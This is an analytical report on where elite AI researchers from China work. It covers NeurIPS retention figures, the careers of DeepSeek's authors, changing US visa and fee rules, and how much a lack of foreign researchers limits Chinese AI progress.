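The supply of graduates grew first. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the number of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had risen nearly tenfold in a decade, though most of them still left the country. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The Economist found that by 2025, nine of the ten universities that had taught the most NeurIPS authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua graduates made up 4 percent of all authors, and graduates of MIT, the leading American university,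 made up 1 percent.

Specialised AI degrees started too late to explain much of China's AI workforce. In 2019, China's education ministry approved the first 35 universities to teach them, and students who enrolled that autumn finished in 2023. Most of the Chinese graduates in the 2025 sample presumably studied older subjects such as computer science, mathematics and electronic engineering.

The retention rate covers only people with a paper at NeurIPS, so it can rise without anyone changing their plans. For example, 60 of 100 graduates might stay in China and 40 go abroad. If a quarter of those in China and half of those abroad publish at NeurIPS, the retention rate is 15 out of 35, or 43 percent. If Chinese laboratories then improve and half of those in China publish at NeurIPS too, the rate rises to 60 percent, although the same 60 people stayed.

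This could explain the whole increase since 2022 if graduates in China became about two-thirds more likely to publish at NeurIPS, relative to graduates abroad. That is possible because Chinese laboratories were growing quickly in those three years, so the real change in where graduates live may be smaller than 12 points.

Separate evidence suggests that fewer people have been leaving China. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) reports that Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. That figure covers all subjects, but American universities are the main route by which Chinese AI researchers reach American jobs.

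### Why more of them stay

Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduates stay because AI jobs in China are easier to find and the United States is harder to enter. Ma calls China's AI industry, which includes DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, "formidable," according to The News International. Sheehan said in a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA that someone who wanted to do the best AI research five or ten years ago had to go to the United States, but that China now has many such opportunities. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, made a similar point. Chinese researchers who work in China also don't have to do their jobs in a second language.

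Entering the United States became harder in several ways. From 2018, Chinese students faced new visa restrictions, long delays in renewing visas and talk of a complete ban, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The United States barred most foreign travellers coming from China in February 2020, and the proclamation that Ma and Yang cite followed that summer. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. In 2025 Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. The withdrawals came too late to affect many people in the 2025 sample.

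The timing gives some idea of how much each reason mattered. Retention rose by 20 points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The current hiring boom can't explain that rise, because researchers submitted their 2022 papers months before ChatGPT set it off, although Chinese technology companies were already hiring AI researchers. Visa restrictions and the pandemic are more likely explanations, but they coincided, and nobody seems to have separated their effects. Retention rose by another 12 points by 2025, two years after China reopened its borders, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

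Better Chinese graduate schools probably matter as much as jobs, though Ma and Yang don't list them. By 2025 about three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample had continued their studies in China. Students usually have to choose a doctoral programme before an employer, and going abroad is less attractive when there is a good laboratory closer to home.

### Why Chinese graduates still make up more of America's researchers

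The study found that Chinese graduates are more likely to stay in China than before, yet they also make up a larger share of the researchers in the United States. IANS wrote that the larger US share defied expectations that political tension and tighter immigration rules would reduce the flow of talent.

In 2022, 46 percent of all sampled authors had a first degree from China, and 43 percent of those worked outside China, which is about 20 percent of the whole sample. In 2025, the figures were 57 and 31 percent, which is about 18 percent of the sample. The share of Chinese graduates working abroad fell considerably, but Chinese graduates made up so much more of the sample that those abroad were still almost as large a part of it.

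The next table applies the same method only to people working in the United States. It combines The Information's figures for the American share with the head counts of Chinese graduates.

| Share of all authors sampled | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese graduates working in the United States | 14.7% | 12.2% |
| Everyone else working in the United States | 31.7% | 22.0% |
| All researchers working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
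| Chinese graduates as a share of those in the United States | 32% | 36% |

The Chinese group in the American workforce shrank by about a sixth while the rest shrank by almost a third, so the Chinese share grew. American graduates account for much of the decline in the rest of the workforce. Their share of the authors sampled fell from 20 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in 2025. India's share of elite researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Yang found that a smaller share of Indian researchers now work in the United States.

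The number of Chinese graduates in the United States almost certainly still rose between 2022 and 2025. An increase of more than about a fifth in the total number of authors would have been enough, and submissions grew by 38 percent in 2025 alone, according to KrASIA.

Chinese graduates who leave China have also become a little less likely to choose the United States. About 74 percent of those working abroad were there in 2022, and about 68 percent in 2025.

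### The researchers who had already left

Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, only ten had gone to China by late 2025. This suggests that the rising retention rate is not the result of large numbers of Chinese researchers returning from America.

Of the 87 still in the United States, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the company researchers were at seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, and three people had founded start-ups. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019.

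The result is consistent with higher retention because the two studies follow different people. In 2019, 37 percent of Chinese graduates in the sample worked in China and 56 percent in the United States. If a tenth of those in the United States went home, the share working in China would rise to about 43 percent. The retention rate in 2025 was 69 percent, so most of the increase must have come from newer researchers, who either never left or went home soon after finishing a degree abroad.

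With a sample of only 100, the true share who returned could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Everyone in the sample was also already publishing at a leading conference in 2019, before the pandemic and the 2020 proclamation. By 2025 many had a professorship or a senior job, and perhaps children in an American school. Someone who finished an American doctorate in 2024 had much less to give up by returning. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin told Nikkei Asia, in the article KrASIA republished, that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them go back to China. This is one person's impression, but it is close to The Economist's finding that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025.

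### DeepSeek's authors

NeurIPS authors are mostly academics and students, so it helps to look inside a company too, and DeepSeek is the best documented. In their June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart found that 53.5 percent of DeepSeek authors with known careers had never had an affiliation outside China.

The method is clearest in the first version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex groups papers by author and records the institution printed on each paper. They put each person's institutions in date order and used them as a career history. They found affiliations for 201 people, 111 of whom had only Chinese ones.

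Forty-nine of the 201 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. A single visit or joint paper could account for a one-year affiliation, so "trained in the United States" overstates the experience of many of them. Only nine had American affiliations for five years or more, and three of those were still in the United States.

In their 2026 update, which added two papers, Johnston and Zegart report that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Those who moved include people who went to places such as Britain, Singapore or Australia, so the earlier estimate that about 56 of the 80 authors with an American affiliation returned is only approximate. Those 80 are the most cited people in the study, averaging 4,108 citations each.

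The main weakness is that OpenAlex can confuse people who have the same name. It warns that it sometimes splits one person's papers among several profiles and sometimes merges several people into one. Chinese names are especially prone to merging, because many different names look identical in the Latin alphabet. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked the profiles of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that they often included other people's papers. For example, the name "Zhang, Zhiguo" was linked to three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people.

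Some of the careers listed for DeepSeek researchers look like such mistakes. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. Two people named on all five early papers are listed as having moved to the United States and stayed there. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and is not known to have had an American career.

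Errors like these add foreign affiliations to people who never left, so the true share of wholly Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5 percent. But OpenAlex also misses some time abroad. A researcher who took a master's degree in London but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

Another 85 of the 356 authors had no usable record. The wholly Chinese share would be 41 percent if all of them had worked abroad and 65 percent if none had. The true figure is probably closer to 65 percent, because people without records tend to be young and have had less time to move. Some of the 85 may not be researchers. Almost a quarter of the 197 authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

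### Foreign training in a homegrown workforce

Many people at DeepSeek never left China, but the Chinese-origin researchers in Ma and Yang's count include returnees. The phrase "talent that never left the country", which Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* uses to describe who built China's frontier AI, is therefore too strong for either DeepSeek as a whole or Chinese AI.

By a rough estimate from The Economist's figures, at most about one in six Chinese graduates working in China has a graduate degree from another country. Of every 100 Chinese graduates in its 2025 sample, about 60 continued their studies in China, so at most 40 took a graduate degree abroad. If 28 percent of those 40 returned, they would make up about 11 of the 68 who now work in China.

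Some returnees have been very influential. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was one of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found. At Carnegie Mellon, he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the world's best-known AI researchers. Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars, and American start-ups build products on its Kimi models. A company like Moonshot can bring in foreign methods through one founder and then hire mostly people who trained in China.

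Researchers could also get foreign training without leaving Beijing. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia, and for years it was the best place in China to learn to do AI research. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* credits Microsoft with the few Chinese AI papers that mattered internationally before about 2021. Its examples are ResNet, the deep residual learning paper, and Swin Transformer, a 2021 paper on image recognition.

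"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the paper that introduced ResNet, had four authors, three of whom went on from such training to Chinese companies. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, which is known for facial recognition, and Shaoqing Ren helped found the self-driving company Momenta. All three had earned their degrees at mainland Chinese universities, so they would count as entirely homegrown in a study of where people had lived and studied, although they did their most famous work for an American employer. Kaiming He, the first author, left for the United States and is now a professor at MIT and a scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网.

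Nobody appears to have published a full count of the laboratory's former staff and interns who now work in Chinese AI, but it did train some of the younger generation. Daya Guo, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, interned there while studying for a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Zegart and Johnston list Guo at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom, possibly because OpenAlex recorded the Beijing internship incorrectly.

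## Will tighter American rules send foreign researchers to China?

American restrictions have probably helped China keep its own graduates. There is almost no evidence so far that the restrictions have also sent Indians, Europeans or other foreigners to China. The newest American rules apply to people of nearly every nationality, but courts have blocked several and others are still proposals. Any effect on research papers will take years to appear.

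### How long a policy takes to reach the data

One student's career shows why IANS cautioned that recent American restrictions may not appear in the data yet.

Rohan, a hypothetical student from Chennai, applies to American doctoral programmes in December 2018 and starts at the University of Washington in autumn 2019. He submits a paper to NeurIPS in May 2025, finishes his doctorate that summer and joins a company in Seattle. Ma and Yang's 2025 figures would count him as a foreign researcher working in the United States because he chose in 2018 to apply there.

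His younger sister reads about new visa fees, applies in December 2025, and goes to Toronto or Beijing instead. If she works at her brother's pace, she will submit her first NeurIPS paper in May 2029 and start her first job in 2032. Some students publish sooner, so the 2028 conference might include a few people like her.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI is a real example of the same lag. He finished his doctorate in four years, about two fewer than usual, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Even so, he had decided to go to America at least four years before he appeared in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample.

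The caution applies less to people who already have jobs. An engineer who loses an American visa in 2026 and moves to Shanghai could appear in the next count under a Chinese employer. The caution also doesn't apply to older restrictions. A Chinese graduate whom the United States turned away in 2020 could have started a doctorate in Beijing that autumn and published at NeurIPS by 2025. The 2025 figures could therefore reflect the 2020 limits on Chinese students, but they came too early to reflect the 2025 and 2026 rules that affect everyone else.

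### What the United States has changed

| American measure | Whom it affects | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 proclamation | Some Chinese graduate students and researchers | In force |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Employers hiring skilled workers from abroad | Renewed in September 2026 despite a court order against it |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Employers whose hires count towards the annual visa limit | Proposed |
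| $70,000 and $30,000 fees for work after graduation | Colleges with foreign students | Proposed |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Most foreign students | Struck down in November 2026 |
| Limits on internships | Foreign students | On hold under a court order |
| Research funding cuts | Laboratories with federal grants | Partly in effect, with deeper cuts proposed |

The 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to organisations that the American government links to China's military. It exempts undergraduates and has no end date. Ma was still asking for its repeal in November 2026, as 凤凰网 reported. The proclamation can keep Chinese students at home, but it gives researchers from other countries, such as India or Germany, no reason to go to China.

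In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the H-1B fee of September 2025 was an unlawful tax. The government appealed on 11 June and won a temporary stay the next day, according to NAFSA, an American association of international educators. An appeals court then refused to suspend the judge's order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). In September 2026 the administration renewed the fee even though the court had blocked it, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

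The government is also trying to charge a similar amount by regulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a $103,265 charge on petitions that count towards the annual limit on new H-1B visas. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from that limit, so a company hiring a machine-learning engineer would pay the charge but a university hiring a professor would not.

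Foreign graduates usually begin working in America under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them stay for a year after a degree, or three years in science and technology. The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, proposes charging $70,000 for the first period and $30,000 for a later one. *Trump Admin. Expects Institutions to Pay $70K OPT Fee* (Alonso, 2026) reports that colleges would have to pay when they recommend a student, and that students approved before the fee takes effect would be exempt. Nearly 290,000 students had OPT permission in 2024.

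The OPT fee was still a proposal on 11 November, when Alonso reported in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (2026) that dozens of institutions had objected to it. Huxiu writes that a court has blocked the fee, but probably confuses it with the H-1B fee, since the government hadn't yet issued a final rule that a court could block.

Two other rules could have disrupted an AI doctorate directly. One would have admitted most foreign students for at most four years before they needed an extension, but an American doctorate normally takes about six. A judge threw it out in November (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*). Under the other, universities were to approve internships only when a degree required them. AI students often spend their summers at technology companies, as Yang did at Google and Meta. Another judge temporarily blocked that guidance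 the same month (The Harvard Crimson, *Federal Judge Temporarily Blocks Restriction on Student Work Authorizations*, 2026).

The funding cuts are harder to challenge one rule at a time. Grant Witness, which tracks federal research funding, counts more than 8,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other agencies have frozen or ended since 2025. The White House has also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for 2027. Huxiu reports both figures but doesn't say how many of the grants were for AI. AI researchers may be less exposed than biologists because technology companies fund so much AI research.

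A rule can put people off even if a court later strikes it down. Students choose a doctoral programme months before they arrive and years before they need a work visa. A student applying in December 2026 can't know whether the OPT fee will exist when she graduates in 2033, so she may prefer a country with more predictable rules.

### Applications, visas and plans to leave

Fewer foreigners are trying to enter American universities. Huxiu cites a spring 2026 survey by an American international education association, which found that 21 percent fewer international students had applied for doctorates starting in 2026–27. Universities admitted 17 percent fewer. New international enrolment at all levels had already fallen by 17 percent in autumn 2025, and the United States issued 23 percent fewer student visas that year than in 2024.

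Admissions fell less than applications, so the average foreign applicant had a slightly better chance of a place than a year earlier. If universities had simply run out of money for doctoral students, that chance should have fallen. Many people seem to have decided not to apply, although some may have done so because they expected fewer funded places.

These figures cover every subject and don't separate Chinese applicants from others. A 21 percent fall could come mostly from Chinese students staying at home, mostly from Indian students no longer choosing America, or from both. It could also be larger or smaller in AI than in other subjects. The travel ban, which the United States extended to 39 countries in January 2026, affects some nationalities far more than others. It covers Iran, which has long sent many engineers to American graduate schools, but not China or India.

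Researchers already in America also talk about leaving. In *Nature*'s 2025 reader poll, three-quarters of respondents said they were considering it, including 79 percent of postdoctoral researchers (548 of 690) and 75 percent of doctoral students (255 of 340). The people most upset by the funding cuts were probably the most likely to answer, and many respondents may have been Americans.

Considering a move is also different from making one. Most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States through the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of the second Trump administration. Huxiu argues that people inside the American system mostly stay and that the real losses are among those who never enter it. It cites Ma and Yang's 89 percent retention rate for the United States, but that is the wrong figure because it covers people who took their first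 degrees there. Sheehan and Zhuang's result supports the conclusion better.

### Where researchers go instead

Europe has the best-documented results. In May 2025 the European Union announced a €500 million programme to attract researchers, and the European Research Council began offering extra laboratory money to people moving from abroad. Applications from the United States for the council's early-career grants rose from 116 to 169 in the latest round, and those for its grants to senior scientists rose from 23 to 114 in a year. These figures are for applications in all sciences, not for researchers who moved.

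France's own programme has funded 46 scholars, according to Huxiu, and 41 of them moved from the United States, including eight from Columbia University, which had lost a lot of federal money. Huxiu doesn't give their nationalities. Some may be French or other European scientists going home, which would make the programme rather like China's. Europe also has low pay and few permanent posts, and European academics think it is too early to know how many of the newcomers will stay.

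Canada announced in its November 2025 budget that it would spend about C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, and promised faster entry for H-1B visa holders. South Korea created a visa in 2025 for senior engineers in advanced industries and their families. Both offers are too new to affect the 2025 conference figures. Hong Kong and Singapore have also gained researchers. Hong Kong's recent university recruits came from the United States, Germany, France and South Korea as well as mainland China.

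Most of the scientists reported to have moved from America to mainland China are Chinese. Yisu Zhou told Times Higher Education that many ethnically Chinese scientists leaving the United States would choose China, Hong Kong, Macao or Singapore, and called this "a gift" to China's scientific ambitions. China's recruits of other nationalities are harder to count than France's 41 arrivals. The Tunisian and Mongolian students in earlier press reports chose China, but neither report attributes their choice to American rules.

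A researcher who can't work in America may not have to leave an American company. Google has one of its largest research bases outside the United States in Zurich, so it could employ an Indian engineer there if it couldn't bring her to California. She would keep her employer and work in English. A Chinese company would have to make an unusually good offer to persuade her to give up both. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies. Google might pay the engineer less in Zurich than in California, but probably still more than a Chinese company would.

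Many others will stay where they are. A student in Bengaluru who gives up on a doctorate at Stanford can take a job at home, which leaves America with one fewer foreign researcher without adding one to China. Ma and Yang found that the share of Indian researchers working in America had declined, but that can't have brought many to China, where only about 76 people in the sample had a first degree from outside China and the United States.

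### Chinese students who stay and foreigners who come

American restrictions could enlarge China's research workforce by keeping Chinese students at home or by diverting foreigners to China. The evidence that they keep Chinese students at home is fairly good. American visa limits are a likely reason for China's higher retention rate, though nobody has separated their effect from that of better opportunities in China.

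More of this is likely if Chinese students account for much of the fall in doctoral applications. Lee thinks the shrinking supply of new students may eventually harm the United States more than the departures of established scientists, since fewer doctoral students now means fewer postdoctoral researchers and professors later. If a fifth of the roughly 1,250 Chinese graduates in America stayed in China instead in a future sample of the same size, China would have 250 more researchers. That is about twice the number of people of foreign origin Ma and Yang found there, and it would raise China's retention rate from 69 to 73 percent.

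At most a few anecdotes suggest that other nationalities are choosing China because of American rules. Such a shift would be new and should be fairly easy to detect. If a tenth of the roughly 1,050 sampled researchers in America with a first degree from neither country moved to China, the foreign share there would rise from just under 3 percent to about 5 percent. A smaller change would be harder to distinguish from chance. In a sample of the same size, the group of 76 would have to grow to about 105 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

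Such a rise still wouldn't prove that American policy caused it, because China might have become more attractive for other reasons. Comparing nationalities would be one way to check. Australians and Canadians can work in the United States on special visas that the H-1B fees don't cover, while Indians depend heavily on the H-1B. If the number of Indian researchers going to China rose after 2025 but the numbers of Australians and Canadians did not, the American fees would be a plausible reason.

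China could provide earlier evidence by publishing counts of new foreign doctoral students and work permits by nationality and field. A student who entered Tsinghua in autumn 2026 would appear in those figures within a year, well before publishing anything at NeurIPS.

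## How far does the lack of foreign researchers hold China back?

The lack of foreign researchers probably makes Chinese AI research somewhat slower and less original, but the shortage of advanced chips probably holds China back more. The lack of foreign researchers could matter more in the 2040s, when the much smaller generations born recently in China reach the age for starting a doctorate. Nobody has measured the effect directly, so the arguments on both sides rely on comparisons with other countries and other fields.

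### Lee Kuan Yew's argument

The best-known argument that China's talent pool is too narrow comes from Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. He told the American political scientist Joseph Nye that China could draw on 1.3 billion people, while the United States could draw on 7 billion and "recombine them in a diverse culture that enhances creativity". Lee thought ethnic nationalism made this impossible in China. Nye reported the conversation in a 2011 article, which Conversable Economist's *The case for high skilled immigration* (2025) quotes. The wording is Nye's recollection, and it varies in later retellings. Lee made a similar point in a 2009 television interview, according to Rappler's *Why Wesley So not unpatriotic*.

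By Lee's figures, China can choose from only 19 percent as many people as the United States. That badly understates China's position in AI, where 57 percent of elite researchers are Chinese graduates. If the United States stopped admitting these graduates, its pool would be smaller than China's. Nye warned in *Perspectives for a China Strategy* (2020) that Lee could be proven wrong if the United States gave up its openness.

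Lee's point about mixing people from different cultures is harder to test. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, had eight authors, six of them born outside the United States. But transformers use the main idea of the equally famous ResNet paper, which came from an all-Chinese team in Beijing. Diverse teams may well have more original ideas on average, but two papers are too few to show whether they do.

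Around the end of 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Dahlia Peterson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted in CSET's *The US-China Tech Wars* that China's difficulty in recruiting abroad would keep hampering its research. They doubted that returnees could make up for it. They reported that fewer than 400 of the more than 7,600 scientists recruited through the Thousand Talents Plan, or about 5 percent, were not Chinese citizens.

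Zwetsloot and Peterson were right that few foreigners would come. But China has since become the largest employer of elite AI researchers, mainly because more of its own graduates stayed, a possibility they gave little weight. China might have done even better with more foreigners, so its progress doesn't prove they were wrong that the lack of foreigners holds it back.

### What foreign researchers could add

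Scientists learn a lot from each other that they never write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Similarly, an AI researcher who has trained a very large model knows which data caused problems and how the team fixed a failing training run. American companies now publish little of this knowledge.

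Chinese graduates who return from American laboratories bring the same experience as foreigners who worked there, and they already speak the language. Foreigners would add more if they had experience that few Chinese researchers have, such as working in European laboratories or on products for Indian or Arabic-speaking users.

Economists have tried to measure how much immigrants add to innovation, mostly in the United States:

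- Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle (2010) compared American states from 1940 to 2000. When immigrant graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 percent.
- Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany. American patenting rose by 31 percent in the refugees' specialities, compared with the specialities of other German chemists.
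- Shai Bernstein and colleagues (2022) found that immigrants were 16 percent of American inventors and produced 23 percent of patents. The team also examined what happened to inventors' collaborators after an early death. Once they included this influence on colleagues, they credited immigrants with 36 percent of innovation.
- George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied the Soviet mathematicians who arrived after 1991. American mathematicians in the same specialities published less afterwards, and total output didn't clearly rise.

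The first result applies poorly to China. One percentage point of China's population is about 14 million people, or 16 times the number of foreigners living there in 2020. Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle also found that immigrants patented more than natives largely because more of them had degrees in science and engineering, an advantage that a foreign machine-learning researcher would not have over a Chinese one.

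The studies of chemists and mathematicians are more useful because they concern small groups of specialists. The refugee chemists helped mainly by drawing new American inventors into their specialities. The Soviet mathematicians competed with Americans for a fairly fixed number of university posts. A foreign researcher in Beijing would probably add most in a speciality where China is weak and employers are expanding. Where laboratories already have plenty of good applicants, hiring a foreigner might mostly mean one fewer job for a Chinese graduate.

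### Smaller generations

China's falling birth rate will eventually reduce the number of potential researchers at home. The table uses birth figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics and takes 24 as a typical age for starting a doctorate.

| Year of birth | Births | Turn 18 | Turn 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 16.5 million | 2020 | 2026 |
| 2016 | about 18 million | 2034 | 2040 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 2038 | 2044 |
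| 2023 | 9.0 million | 2041 | 2047 |
| 2025 | 7.9 million | 2043 | 2049 |

The number of people in China reaching doctoral age will stay near or above today's level until about 2041, then fall by 2049 to less than half its 2040 level. The decline is therefore irrelevant to the present shortage of foreign researchers. *America needs talent*, an opinion article in The Spectator, notes that the people who will enter China's workforce over the next twenty years are already born. Nye cited a projection that China's workforce would shrink by 9 percent over about fifteen years while the American workforce grew by 5 percent. That projection covers the whole economy, so little can be inferred from it about a few thousand researchers.

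Even in the 2040s, a fall in the number of young people may not reduce the number of AI researchers proportionately. China's share of NeurIPS authors nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, even though the number of people reaching adulthood each year was falling for much of the time those authors were growing up. The share rose because universities improved and students rushed into AI. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. For China to produce as many researchers from those born in 2025 as from those born in 2016, more than twice as large a share of them would have to become researchers.

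Foreign recruitment could help at that point, because there are so few elite researchers. If the home-grown group in Ma and Yang's sample halved, China would lose about 2,030 people, 17 times the number of foreign-origin researchers it has now. The decline would also affect the United States, since more than a third of its elite researchers are Chinese graduates. A forecast this far ahead is uncertain, because AI systems may be doing much of the research by the 2040s.

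### The gap between Chinese and American models

China is already close to the United States in AI, which is the main evidence that the lack of foreign researchers matters little. Its leading companies mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the best American models are proprietary and available only through their developers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days, counting from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, and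 it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chinese companies therefore lead in open-weight models by about three months, with almost no foreign employees.

Other estimates of the gap are larger. A Mozilla report put it at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of another). Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. American companies may therefore be further ahead than public comparisons show.

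A small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that China's researchers could have got this far on their own. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the sources of Chinese capability into those that are home-grown (computing power, talent and data) and those derived from the United States (including distillation, smuggled chips and returnees). If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, its researchers have been good at following American work and have had less need to develop new methods themselves. An American slowdown would better test whether they can advance on their own, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

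China also benefits from research that foreigners publish. Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives an example in a chapter that Conversable Economist quotes. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan invented polar codes, a way of protecting data from errors in transmission, and the Chinese company Huawei commercialised them for 5G mobile networks. Arıkan had studied in America and went home after failing to get a green card. Huawei could use his idea without him moving to Shenzhen because he had published it, but an outsider can't pick up an unpublished AI training method this way.

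### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

Leaders of Chinese AI companies complain much more about chips than about staff. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 marks out of 100 in December 2026 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In January, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin said the Americans could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve customers.

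Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Liang also said that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but that DeepSeek hoped to develop such people itself.

These leaders have reasons to emphasise chips. Blaming an American ban is less embarrassing than blaming their own teams, and their companies may hope for looser controls or more help from Beijing. Their complaint is still plausible, because Chinese models are hard to run on Chinese chips. DIGITIMES's *China's next AI frontier is silicon, not smarter models* (2026) describes doing so at scale as harder than building the best model.

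Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. MiniMax redesigned its M4 model so that the attention stage, which relates different parts of a text to each other, uses only about 0.2 percent of the data in its calculations. Yan said that this and other changes had made the model 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. A chip shortage therefore makes engineers who can find such savings more valuable, wherever they come from, and China already seems to have many of them.

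Some leaders do think China's AI workforce has a weakness, though they don't describe it as a lack of foreigners. Liang said in the same interview that the real difference between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said in January 2026 that China needed more people willing to take risks on completely new approaches. Both men were talking about habits and incentives in Chinese companies, and foreigners who joined them would face the same pressure to produce quick results.

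Brookings raises a similar worry about exam-driven education in China, but argues that in such a large system, even a small proportion of excellent graduates is a large number of people. This is a convincing argument about the supply of skilled engineers, but less so about originality, which may depend on how varied people's training and ideas are.

### Hiring foreigners outside China

Chinese companies can employ foreigners without bringing them to China. Huawei, for example, has research centres in several European countries. In 2021 it hired Laurent Lafforgue, a French winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to work in Paris. He would probably not have moved to Shenzhen, and working in Paris let him keep his home, his language and his French colleagues.

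An overseas laboratory may also be able to use chips that American rules keep out of China. But it can't easily provide daily contact with the main team. An engineer in Zurich won't overhear colleagues in Beijing discussing why a training run failed, and Chinese students won't learn from working beside her. The host government can also restrict the laboratory or its access to chips.

Researchers like Lafforgue don't work in China, so a count by location would leave them out. But in 2019 MacroPolo counted researchers by where their employer had its headquarters, and under that rule a machine-learning researcher at Huawei's Paris office would have counted as working in China. If Ma and Yang kept that rule, some of their 118 foreign-origin researchers may never have lived in China.

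Singapore's universities are another source of talent, and Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Trip.com all stepped up recruitment there in 2026, according to People Matters' *China’s AI talent hunt turns Singapore campuses into recruitment battlegrounds*. Average pay for outstanding master's and doctoral graduates rose from about 1 million yuan a year to about 1.5 million (about $210,000), and the strongest candidates can earn at least double that. But the companies favour people who can work directly with Chinese-speaking headquarters, so this recruitment brings in people with good foreign training but does little to attract talented researchers who don't speak Chinese.

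People Matters links the recruitment to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that China will be short of four million AI professionals by 2030. Foreign researchers couldn't fill that gap. A rough estimate puts their number in Chinese AI at 1,400, and even ten times as many would cover only 0.35 percent of the shortfall. Most of the missing workers would presumably apply AI in ordinary businesses, and China will have to train them itself.

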